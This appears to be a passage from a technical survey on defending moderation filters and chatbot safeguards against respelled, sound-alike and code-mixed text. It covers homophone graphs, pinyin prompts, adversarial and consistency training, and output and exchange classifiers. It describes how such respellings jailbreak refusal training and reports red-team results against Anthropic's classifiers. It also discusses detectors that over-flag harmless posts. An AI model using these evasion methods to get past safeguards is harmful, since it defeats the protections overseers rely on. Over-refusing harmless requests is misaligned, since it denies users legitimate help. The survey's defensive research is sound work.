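| VIPER (accents) | 100% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alikes) | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger (typos made by rule) | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| ANTHRO (human-written variants) | 85% | 87% | 84% |

The first two normalisers nearly stop the attacks they were designed for, because an accented "á" can plausibly stand for only one letter, "a". They do nothing against the other two attacks, which mostly use ordinary letters.

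NeuSpell helps more against typos generated by rules than against spellings that people invented. Averaged across BERT and RoBERTa, it lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Most of ANTHRO's decline was on BERT, where its success rate fell from 75% to 63%. On RoBERTa it fell by less than three points. A spelling corrector may well leave variants such as "democRATs" unchanged, and those could affect only RoBERTa, which would help explain the difference.

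### Why a dictionary and an edit limit are not enough

A typical spelling corrector has a dictionary of correct words, and often a list of common misspellings. If a word isn't in the dictionary, the corrector looks for the nearest word in the dictionary, usually within a fixed number of edits. The limit is necessary because enough edits can turn almost any short word into any other.

People can easily exceed a spelling corrector's edit limit while keeping a word readable. "Capitaaaal" is three edits from "capital", so a corrector that allows two will not connect them. Raising the limit to three would catch this spelling but not one with another "a", and it would also make "week" a possible correction of "wish".

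NeuSpell learned from examples instead of relying only on such rules, but Le and colleagues point out that those examples were common misspellings and words with randomly altered letters. Random alterations are more like TextBugger's typos than like "kapital". A homophone such as "capitol" is in the dictionary, so a corrector that checks words one at a time has no basis for changing it.

The attack in this test could also try many variants, and ANTHRO needs only one that gets past the corrector and lowers the classifier's score. Suppose a corrector repairs 80% of variants and the attacker has ten to try. If the corrector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it repairs all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A person who posts a comment once, without seeing any score, fails 80% of the time. The 7.5 points therefore measure protection against a persistent attacker, and a corrector may do better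 against casual users.

### Looking up words by sound

A defence against sound-alike spellings can compare words by pronunciation, with no limit on how many edits separate their spellings. This is easier in Chinese than in English because each Chinese character has one or a few known readings. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines this comparison with a list of toxic words and uses a language model to reject false matches.

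Their program first builds a homophone graph, a network in which each point is a character and a line joins any two that can sound alike. It joins two characters if they share at least one pinyin reading, ignoring tone. To allow for regional accents, it also matches "n" with "l", "zh" with "z", "ch" with "c", and "sh" with "s" at the start of a syllable, and "n" with "ng" at the end.

The method also needs a list of toxic words. Published Chinese lists often include popular disguised spellings alongside the original words, so Ma and colleagues changed the disguised spellings back by hand and removed the duplicates. This left 387 words for the main test.

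The program then compares every stretch of text with every listed word of the same length. A stretch matches if each of its characters is joined to the corresponding character in the listed word. For example, if the Chinese quiz site lists 北京 (*Běijīng*), both 被经 and 背景 ("background") match. This way, nobody has to write out the hundreds of possible spellings.

Matching alone produces far too many false alarms, as it would have done on Weibo. For example, 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"), because the program ignores tones and treats "gan" and "gang" as alike. The language model therefore compares two versions of the sentence, one as written and one with the listed word put in:

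log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the listed word)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. If the result is negative, the listed word fits better, and the program substitutes it.

Suppose a player writes 中国的首都是背景 ("The capital of China is background"). The model might give this sentence a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, and the version with 北京 ("Beijing") a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The difference between their base-10 logarithms is −14 − (−10) = −4, so the program restores 北京. For a sentence about the background of a photograph, the two probabilities might be reversed, in which case the difference would be +4 and the program would leave the sentence alone.

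Comparing whole sentences lets the model use the words both before and after a disguised word. A version of the program that used only the preceding words, as most chatbots do when predicting text, did worse. If there are several matches, the program first makes the replacement that gives the largest improvement, then recalculates the others, because each restored word makes the context clearer. Making all the replacements at once was less accurate.

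### How well the homophone graph worked

Ma and colleagues tested the program on the homophone posts from ToxiCloakCN, with two filters. One used BERT, which predicts each character of the suspect word from the text on both sides. The other used Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters. In the table, precision is the share of the program's character changes that were correct, and recall is the share of disguised characters that it restored.

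| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching without a filter | 9.7% | 77.8% | 0.17 |
| Matching with BERT | 83.0% | 54.5% | 0.66 |
| Matching with Baichuan2-7B | 90.4% | 64.1% | 0.75 |

Without a filter, nine out of ten changes were wrong. The language model filtered out nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected some correct changes to words that really were disguised.

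On a second set of posts, matching alone already had a precision of 86%, and the filter raised it to 99.7%. These posts came from a search for the same 115 words that Ma and colleagues used as their list, so most matches were probably genuine even before filtering. Ordinary posts would contain far fewer of the listed words, and matching alone would be much less precise on them.

A general Chinese spelling corrector, Simple-CSC, had an F1 score of 0.44 on the ToxiCloakCN posts, and GPT-4o scored 0.10 when asked to correct the disguised words. Ma and colleagues' program had a large advantage because GPT-4o's instructions didn't include the list of toxic words, so the comparison can't show that GPT-4o is bad at recognising homophones in general.

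Three human judges found a smaller gap between the programs than automatic scoring did. They read 200 restored posts and decided whether any disguise remained. They approved 89% of the posts from the Baichuan2 version and 77% from Simple-CSC, whereas automatic scoring had accepted 81% and 64% over the whole set. Automatic scoring counts any difference from the original as an error, even if it hardly matters. In one post, for example, 女省 stood for 女生 (*nǚshēng*, "girls"). The character 省 has a second reading, *xǐng*, so the program restored the word as 女性 (*nǚxìng*, "women").

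The weakest point is the list, because the disguises in both tests came from a program that used essentially the same lists to choose which words to replace. Nearly every hidden word was therefore one the defence already knew. Ma and colleagues say that their method restores disguised forms of known words and doesn't discover new insults. It also can't handle emojis, characters split into parts, or words that imitate the sound of another language.

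The graph itself needs much less upkeep. Pronunciations change slowly, so a new homophone for an old word usually requires no update, which is an advantage over a filter that must be trained on each disguise. When Ma and colleagues replaced the graph with one that covered 20,992 characters, nearly six times as many, the F1 score for restoring whole sentences fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. Using a newer language model as the filter did not help either; Qwen3.5-7B scored 0.67, slightly below the older Baichuan2.

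The procedure is not specific to insults. With a list of forbidden political terms, the same program would undo the disguises that Weibo users rely on. Ma and colleagues require people to ask permission before using it, and they promise to refuse government agencies and companies close to those agencies. However, anyone could rebuild the method from the published description.

### Giving the model the pronunciation

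A platform that already uses a language model as a moderator could try the simpler approach of adding the pinyin to the prompt. The model then doesn't have to work out the pronunciation, a step GPT-4o skipped when it mistook a disguised insult for a remark about a building.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether adding pinyin helps detection. Xiao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it made detection worse for all their models. Guo and colleagues tried it again on the 500 real comments from RedNote and found that it helped.

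| Model and test | Text only | Text and pinyin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RedNote comments (F1) | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RedNote comments (F1) | 0.627 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o, ToxiCloakCN (macro F1) | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToxiCloakCN (macro F1) | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, ToxiCloakCN (macro F1) | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B, ToxiCloakCN (macro F1) | 0.669 | 0.651 |

The two studies disagree much less in the detailed results. In Xiao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o improved slightly, both with the Chinese instructions in the table and with English ones (0.709 to 0.719). Only the three small models got worse, and they hardly changed with English instructions. GPT-4o improved in both studies, and the most likely explanation is that a model has to read pinyin well before it can benefit.

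The RedNote comments also often contain near-homophones with a different tone, unlike Xiao and colleagues' automatically disguised posts. Guo and colleagues supplied the pinyin without tone marks, so these near-homophones looked identical to the original words. This may be why GPT-4o gained more from pinyin on the RedNote comments, although the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

Even there, the gain was modest. With pinyin, GPT-4o still missed 125 of the 250 offensive comments, down from 141, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. Qwen2.5-32B missed 105, down from 119, with two more false alarms. These are differences of about 15 comments in a small collection.

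Adding pinyin can also lower a model's score on posts that aren't disguised. On Xiao and colleagues' original posts, GPT-4o's score with Chinese instructions fell from 0.796 to 0.763, a larger change than its gain on the disguised versions. Since most posts on a real platform are written normally, it would make sense to add pinyin only to posts that already look suspicious.

### Describing the kinds of disguise

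The prompt can also explain how people disguise words. Firoozfar and colleagues sorted coded expressions into 11 classes with 33 subtypes, by how a reader recovers the meaning. One class is sound-alike spelling, and others include look-alike characters, ciphers, abbreviations, blends such as "covidiot", emojis and translation into another language. About 15% of the expressions in their collection fit more than one class.

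Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, and two people marked the coded expressions in each. About 45% of the posts contained at least one. Three language models then judged whether each post contained a coded expression. Each model received six versions of the prompt: one without a taxonomy, four with older taxonomies and one with the new taxonomy. All six included the same four examples. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese restaurant reviews collected by Wan and colleagues, without adapting the taxonomy to Chinese. The table shows the share of posts or reviews that each model judged correctly.

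| Model and posts | No taxonomy | Best older taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4, English | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 58.3% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chinese | 71.9% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4, Chinese | 54.9% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

The new taxonomy gave the best results every time, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English posts it improved on a prompt with no taxonomy by only one percentage point. With GPT-5.4, its lead over the best older taxonomy came almost entirely from Bluesky, where macro F1 rose by 12.1 points, compared with 0.8 on TikTok. A poor description can also reduce accuracy, since GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the older taxonomies than with none.

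GPT-5.4's recall on posts with sound-alike spellings was 65% without a taxonomy, 71% with the best older one and 76% with the new one. The improvement was much larger for ciphers and similar codes, from 59% without a taxonomy to 95%. The new taxonomy had less to add for sound-alike spellings because older ones already covered them. Telling a model that text may be written backwards also gives it a way to decode the text, but if it is told that a word may imitate another word's sound, it still has to work out which word was meant.

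This taxonomy should stay useful longer than a list of disguised words, because new respellings still fit an existing category. The good results on Chinese reviews support this, but all the English posts come from a period of about eight months, so nobody has yet tested it on coded language from a later year.

The models had to find coded language whether or not it was harmful, so "seggs" in a sex education video counts as a correct detection. With the method, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the posts with coded language, up from 60%, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of the other posts, up from 7%. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening and warn against using it as an automatic rule.

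### Blocking text that looks odd

A filter could skip the decoding and block any prompt that looks unlike normal writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity is

e^(−average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities).

If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, its perplexity is 100, the same as if both had a probability of 1/100. Strings of random characters have much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences.

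Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of their harmful prompts and of 460 harmless ones. They had trained GPT-4o mini to rewrite the harmless prompts in the same style, including the mix of Hindi and English and the respelled words.

| Form of the prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| English scenario | 23.4 | 26.0 |
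| Code-mixed and respelled | 419.8 | 440.2 |

The filter can easily detect unusual writing, but it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A threshold of 100, for instance, would separate the typical English prompt from the typical respelled one, but it would block a respelled request for a recipe as readily as a harmful request. The harmless prompts scored slightly higher than the harmful ones. These scores are averages, so individual prompts will vary, but they give no reason to expect a better threshold to help.

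The figures also don't show how much of the increase comes from respelling. GPT-2 learned mainly from English text, so Hindi in Latin letters would probably raise its perplexity even in the usual spelling. Such a filter would most affect people who normally write this way.

Ma and colleagues' filter also relies on how probable a sentence is, but it compares two versions of the same sentence. An unusual style affects both versions, so much of its influence cancels out. A perplexity filter compares a sentence with a fixed threshold, so an unusual style alone can push the sentence over it. High perplexity might still help a platform decide which messages to decode, provided it judges the decoded text and doesn't block a message just for being odd.

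### When bad messages are rare

In most of the tests described here, about half of the texts were offensive or coded. The share is much smaller in real traffic, so a low false alarm rate can matter more than high recall.

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is bad. A filter catches 95% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million messages:

- 100 are bad, and the filter catches 95 of them.
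- 999,900 are good, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

The precision is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or 0.94%. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is bad, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all messages correctly. Increasing the recall to 100% would only raise the precision to 0.99%. For half of the flagged messages to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

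If GPT-5.4 had the same error rates as on the English posts, the prompt with the new taxonomy would lead it to detect about 15 of the 19 coded reviews among Wan and colleagues' 5,391 and wrongly flag about 537 of the rest. This is a rough estimate because its error rates on Chinese reviews are different, but the false alarms would almost certainly outnumber the real cases.

A filter with a precision of 0.94% is useless for automatic blocking, but it reduces a million messages to about 10,000. At 30 seconds each, a person could check those in about 84 hours. A second automatic check with the same error rates would leave roughly 90 bad messages and 100 good ones, if its errors were independent of the first's. If both checks wrongly flagged the same innocent homophones, nearly all the false alarms would remain.

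## Training models to treat spellings alike

A developer can train the safeguard model to react to "kapital" as it does to "capital", instead of normalising the text. The software then doesn't have to guess the intended word and rewrite the message. However, the model may learn a cruder rule than the developer intended, such as treating every odd spelling as a violation.

### Sound codes and disguised examples

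The most direct way to make a model treat spellings alike is to remove the spelling from its input. In 2022, Le and colleagues replaced each word of a comment with its Soundex++ code and trained a small neural network to classify comments from the codes alone. "Garbage" and "gaarbage" both become GA612, so the classifier receives the same input for either spelling.

Le and colleagues also tried adversarial training, or training on disguised examples. They collected a second set of human-written spellings from 34 million news comments, separate from the texts that supplied the attack's spellings. They then fine-tuned BERT on equal numbers of original and disguised comments.

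The table compares both defences with BERT alone and with BERT behind the three normalisers. The mixed attack can use either ANTHRO's human-written variants or TextBugger's typos.

| Defence | ANTHRO: toxic comments | ANTHRO: hate speech | ANTHRO: cyberbullying | Mixed: toxic comments | Mixed: cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 82% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| Normalisers | 65% | 64% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
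| Adversarial training | 41% | 30% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound codes only | 14% | 2% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

The sound-only classifier did extremely well against ANTHRO, but the test was nearly circular because ANTHRO only uses variants with the same Soundex++ code as the original word. If the attack and the defence had used exactly the same codes, no variant could have changed the classifier's input, and the attack's success rate would have been zero. The classifier would still treat a respelling outside the scheme, such as "kapital", as an unrelated word.

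TextBugger's typos exploit the same weakness. For example, changing "garbage" to "garage" changes the word's phonetic code from GA612 to GA620. When the attack could use such edits, it fooled the sound-only classifier slightly more often than it fooled undefended BERT.

Ignoring spelling also discards useful information. "Capital" and "capitol" share the code CA134, so the classifier has to rely on the surrounding codes to tell which word was meant. The success rates don't measure how many ordinary comments it misjudges for this reason, because they cover only texts it classified correctly before the attack.

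Adversarial training worked less well against ANTHRO but better against the mixture. The human spellings used in training include repeated letters, symbols and odd capitals as well as sound-alikes, so the defense didn't depend on a single rule. An attacker who could keep trying spellings still beat it about 70% of the time. It did much better against spellings chosen at random. The share of toxic comments it caught stayed fairly steady when human-written variants replaced up to half the words, whereas Perspective's share fell.

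### How far the training carries over

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, had tested adversarial training under easier conditions, with no attacker searching for the most effective spelling. Their program disguised toxic words by scrambling letters, inserting look-alike characters or substituting a similarly spelled word, and it padded comments with repeated harmless phrases. They trained BERT on comments disguised by the same program.

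| Recall of BERT | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised text | 91% | 72% |
| Disguised text | 60% | 34% |
| Disguised text, after adversarial training | 77% | 45% |

Although BERT had been trained on exactly these kinds of disguise, it regained only about half of the lost recall on Wikipedia comments and a quarter on tweets. Its F1 score on normal text also fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65 on the comments and from 0.73 to 0.69 on the tweets.

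The program chose its targets from a list of toxic words. Kurita and colleagues consider this a major limitation because a real attacker can easily switch to other words. They also cite work on machine translation by Belinkov and Bisk, who found that training on artificial errors helped with similar artificial errors but not with the ones people make.

As their own alternative, they trained a model to restore a disguised word from its letters and the words around it, then fed the model's internal values to a classifier. This handled altered letters better than BERT did, but padding worse. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave a recall of 80% on the Wikipedia comments, higher than either model alone. The two made different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

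A more recent experiment found some transfer between kinds of noise. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that random letter edits change a text's token sequence six to ten times as much as word edits at the same noise level. Yet training on either letter noise or word noise cut a model's sensitivity to letter noise from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means that its output didn't change. So training can make a model steadier in general, at least against random noise, though an attacker who picks the most damaging edit is a harder test.

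### When a few examples make a model flag too much

Large language models can learn a task from very few examples, so adversarial training seems to need little data. Yang and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini with three of their Chinese disguises. In one test they put ten labeled examples of each disguise, with short explanations, into the prompt. In the other they fine-tuned the model on 10, 20 or 40 examples.

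| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emojis detected | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59% | 51% | 73% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of each disguise in the prompt | 87% | 92% | 88% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning made the detector catch almost all toxic posts, but it also flagged about 30.6% of harmless ones, which made it almost useless. One harmless post it flagged admired somebody for running five kilometres every day and joked that the writer's own leg would break. Quadrupling the examples to 40 did not reduce false alarms, as the model then flagged 31.3% of harmless texts.

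According to the paper's abstract, both methods may cause this overcorrection, but the paper's figures show it mainly for fine-tuning. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate by just over one percentage point, and DeepSeek-V3's only from 2.2% to 2.5%.

Models that got better at detecting disguised text did not necessarily get better at reading it. When Yang and colleagues checked for misinterpretations, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the split characters and 60% of the pinyin initials with examples in the prompt. It correctly flagged one insult that compared someone to a monkey, but read the split character for "monkey" as "dog". Such a model has mostly learned to treat strange writing as suspicious, which is easier to learn from ten examples than how to decode it.

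The harmless texts in this test were ordinary posts. A tougher test would use harmless posts with playful spellings, which make up half of Guo and colleagues' RedNote collection. None of the three disguises tested was a homophone. Overcorrection could be worse with homophones, because the disguise is itself an ordinary word and the model might start treating that word as suspect everywhere.

### Copying the answer to the plain version

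Aswal and Jaiswal retrained Llama 3 8B without labelling anything as harmful. Their probes had detected respelled harmful requests in the model's middle layers but not in its late ones. They therefore froze the model up to layer 17 and retrained the later layers on pairs of prompts, one in plain English and the other a code-mixed, respelled version of it. They used the model's own reaction to the English prompt as the target for the respelled one.

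Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and this experiment added two losses together. The alignment loss compares what happens inside the model:

alignment loss = average over the retrained layers of (1 − cos(h_English, h_respelled))

Here h is the average of a layer's internal values over all the tokens in a prompt, and cos is cosine similarity. A layer whose two averages have a similarity of 0.6 contributes 0.4.

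The distillation loss compares what the model is about to write:

distillation loss = τ² × sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

For each token in the vocabulary, p is the probability that it comes next after the English prompt, and q is the probability that it comes next after the respelled prompt. Dividing the model's raw scores by the constant τ = 2 before converting them to probabilities gives unlikely tokens more influence. It also shrinks the loss, which the factor τ² corrects.

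Suppose the quiz site's chatbot can begin its reply only with "Sorry" or "Paris". Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after "What is the capital of France?", and 0.3 and 0.7 after the respelled version. The sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79, and multiplying by τ² gives a loss of about 3.2. Training lowers the loss towards zero by making "Sorry" more likely after the respelled question.

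Aswal and Jaiswal tested each loss separately as well as together.

| Retraining | Attack success | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Alignment loss only | 40% | 42% |
| Distillation loss only | 19% | 86% |
| Both losses | 22% | 91% |

Distillation accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. It also brought the late layers' internal values closer together, although its loss did not target them. The alignment loss alone had the same effect on those values, but it barely reduced harmful answers and more than halved the relevance of the replies. Internal values can evidently become similar in ways unrelated to refusal. Adding the alignment loss to distillation kept more answers relevant but let slightly more attacks through.

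### What the retraining left open

An attack success rate of 22% is still high for a safeguard. The method copies the chatbot's reaction to English prompts, so it can't make the chatbot safer than it already is in English. Llama answered only 6% of the harmful English prompts in the main experiment. Those were different prompts, but the gap suggests that the method fell far short of fully reproducing the English reaction.

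The retraining covered only Hindi mixed with English. The 521 test prompts came from an automatic version of Aswal and Jaiswal's rewriting method, so they contained the same kind of disguise. It is unknown how the retrained model would handle Arabizi, look-alike letters or Chinese homophones. Aswal and Jaiswal leave other languages to future work.

The effect on harmless prompts is also unknown. The relevance score leaves out refusals, so a chatbot could refuse every respelled recipe request and still keep a perfect score. The outcome would depend on the training pairs, which the paper doesn't describe in detail. With only harmful pairs, the model could learn to refuse anything written in respelled Hindi and English, much as GPT-4o-mini learned to flag harmless posts. Adding harmless pairs would let the same loss teach it to keep answering harmless prompts. Aswal and Jaiswal had harmless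 prompts in this style from their perplexity test and could have used them to check for unnecessary refusals.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) is based on the premise that refusal training often teaches models a shortcut, which is to refuse whenever certain words appear. A model that has learned this shortcut refuses harmless requests that contain those words and may answer harmful ones that avoid them. The method therefore pairs harmful requests with similar ones that have harmless intent, and it is tested for false refusals on three collections of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. For sound-alike spellings, the equivalent would be to train on both harmful and harmless respelled requests, so that the odd spelling doesn't predict the right response.

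### Consistency as a general method

Aswal and Jaiswal's distillation resembles a broader technique, consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt is wrapped in a jailbreak. The target answers come from the model being trained, so the method doesn't need a separate set of refusals.

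The technique can work with few examples. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful prompts with their jailbroken versions for training and another 100 for testing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the technique to other parts of the network, such as the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others.

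These jailbreaks rely on framing such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and their key words may be spelled normally. A developer could use the method to pair "capital" with "kapital" instead. But Aswal and Jaiswal got a poor result with the alignment loss, which is a reason for caution about versions of the method that match only internal values.

Another approach is to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on the finding that a model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions in its activations. They found that a model that misses the harm in a prompt can still recognise it in its own answer as it writes. Their fine-tuning ties the two directions together in both the prompt and the answer. In their tests, it balanced safety and usefulness better than six other methods, without more false refusals.

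This approach could suit sound-alike spellings particularly well. A user may write "kapital", but a chatbot that understands the question will probably use standard spelling in its answer, which gives the model another chance to stop. It would need testing with respelled prompts, because the model has to begin a harmful answer before it can recognise one.

### Bytes instead of word pieces

If unfamiliar tokens are part of the problem, a developer could change the tokeniser. A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary and treats each byte of text as a token, with one byte for each unaccented Latin letter. The spellings "capital" and "kapital" then differ in one token out of seven, whereas an ordinary tokeniser may split them completely differently.

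Altıntaş and colleagues included one byte-level tokeniser, ByT5, among their fourteen. The model that used it lost 4% of its accuracy on English questions with spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11% for all the models and 18% for the worst. Its advantage was smaller in the other four languages, where it lost 6% compared with an average of 8%.

A model with an ordinary tokeniser, Comma, also got this result, losing 5% on the same English questions. The most robust model across all the tests used TokenMonster, a tokeniser with a small English vocabulary that limits how many different token sequences can represent the same word. That model lost 17% on average, compared with 22% for the byte-level model.

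Byte-level models also take more computing power to run because they need more tokens for the same text. In this study, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 and 471 gigabytes with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2. Rabe and colleagues note that some designs group the bytes inside the model to reduce the computation. Their own method adds information about each token's letters, which is a smaller change and works with existing tokenisers.

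None of this gives a model information about sound. "Kwik" and "quick" look almost as different in bytes as they do in tokens. The Chinese characters 北 and 背 are both pronounced *bei*, with different tones, but each takes three bytes and they differ in all three. Using bytes also wouldn't remove the confusion between "week" and "weak", which doesn't come from how the words are split.

Training a chatbot to read unusual spellings better could make it less safe, by the logic of mismatched generalisation, unless its refusal training improves too. Altıntaş and colleagues tested only whether models could answer questions, not whether they refused harmful ones.

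### Varying how a word is split

A developer who wants to keep the tokeniser can vary how it splits words during training. Normally it splits each word the same way every time. "Revolution" might always be a single token, even though the vocabulary also contains "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", which together spell it. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, splitting the words into tokens at random.

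After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94% of the questions correctly with the usual splits and about 64% with random ones. After fine-tuning with enough variation, the difference almost disappeared. A program then searched for the splits that caused the most errors. On those, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while the best model fine-tuned with variation still reached 69.6%. Fine-tuning with variation hardly changed accuracy on the usual splits, and the model needed no more computation to run. Putting ten varied examples in the prompt of a larger model helped much less.

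The method is relevant to refusal because, as Steger and colleagues recount, earlier researchers had broken models' safety training by changing only how words were split. The suggested cause is that training on small, carefully edited datasets exposes the model to only one way of splitting each word. This is a narrower version of the gap that Wei and colleagues described.

Users usually can't choose how a chatbot splits a word, but they can change the split by misspelling the word. Varied splitting only partly prepares a model for this. It can teach the model that "ha" followed by "te" means "hate", but "haet" becomes "ha" and "et", which spell something else. The model still needs examples of the respelling or enough knowledge of spelling to work it out. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that most research on varied splitting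 concerns English, so the method's value for languages such as Hindi or Chinese is less certain.

### How steady current models are

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models still need such training. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than several other models and came close to human readers. But Altıntaş and colleagues found that much larger models trained for far longer were only modestly more robust than their own small ones.

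Harmless changes to a text still affect newer models' answers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which such changes lowered accuracy by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models.

Average accuracy can hide much of this instability. When Tran swapped easily confused words in a set of science questions, about fifty of each model's answers changed, but its overall score stayed nearly the same because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Such changes don't cancel out in a safeguard, because a user whose request is refused can respell it and try again.

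## Checking answers, accounts and behaviour instead of spelling

When a user keeps respelling a refused request, the service has a record of the failed attempts. If the chatbot eventually answers, its answer usually shows what the request meant, even if the spelling disguised it.

### Checking the answer

A chatbot usually answers a respelled question in standard spelling, so the quiz site can run the reply through an output classifier, which is a safety classifier for answers, and block it without decoding "kapital". If the chatbot misunderstands the question, as GPT-4 often did with Arabizi, the reply contains nothing to block. Google's filter on generated pictures also checks the output, and a music service can compare the finished song with existing recordings when respelled lyrics get past its lyric filter.

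*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one classifier to check requests to its Claude models and another to check their answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language, which allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). To produce training data for the classifiers, a language model writes many requests and answers for each category, and software then translates them, paraphrases them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.

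The training set for the first version contained altered copies of both harmful and harmless text. This should make a classifier less likely to treat odd writing as a violation in itself. GPT-4o-mini did so after fine-tuning on ten examples. Using more kinds of alteration generally improved the classifiers.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. On the quiz site, the score might be 0.1 after "The", 0.3 after "The capital of" and 0.8 after "The capital of France is". With a threshold of 0.5, the software would stop the answer before the player sees "Paris".

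Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their prompts, about 14% succeeded against the model's own refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. But this first version of the system was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

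An improved version of the classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of a new set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance, and increased computation by 23.7%. The jailbreaks included ciphers, translations and rewordings, so the overall rate doesn't show how well the classifiers would do against sound-alike spellings.

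Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the question and answer together

Attackers can also get a model to disguise its answers, and a classifier that checks only the answer may then label it harmless. But a model that has to write in an unusual way makes more mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other.

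Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the question. Running a larger model over every answer made this 50% more expensive than the 2025 design, so they added a cheap first check. In the final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange using values that Claude has already computed. If its score is high enough, the software also runs a separate classifier and combines the two:

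final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The probe's positive score outweighs the classifier's negative score, and the system would block the exchange if its threshold were 0.5.

The probe may work well on respelled requests because it uses every layer of the model, including the middle ones, where Aswal and Jaiswal's probes worked best. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, probes that used fewer layers let more jailbreaks through. Nobody has published a test of this system on sound-alike spellings alone.

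The table compares four designs. A "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious holes | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
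| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design used 3.5% as much compute as the first. If the first adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the last adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

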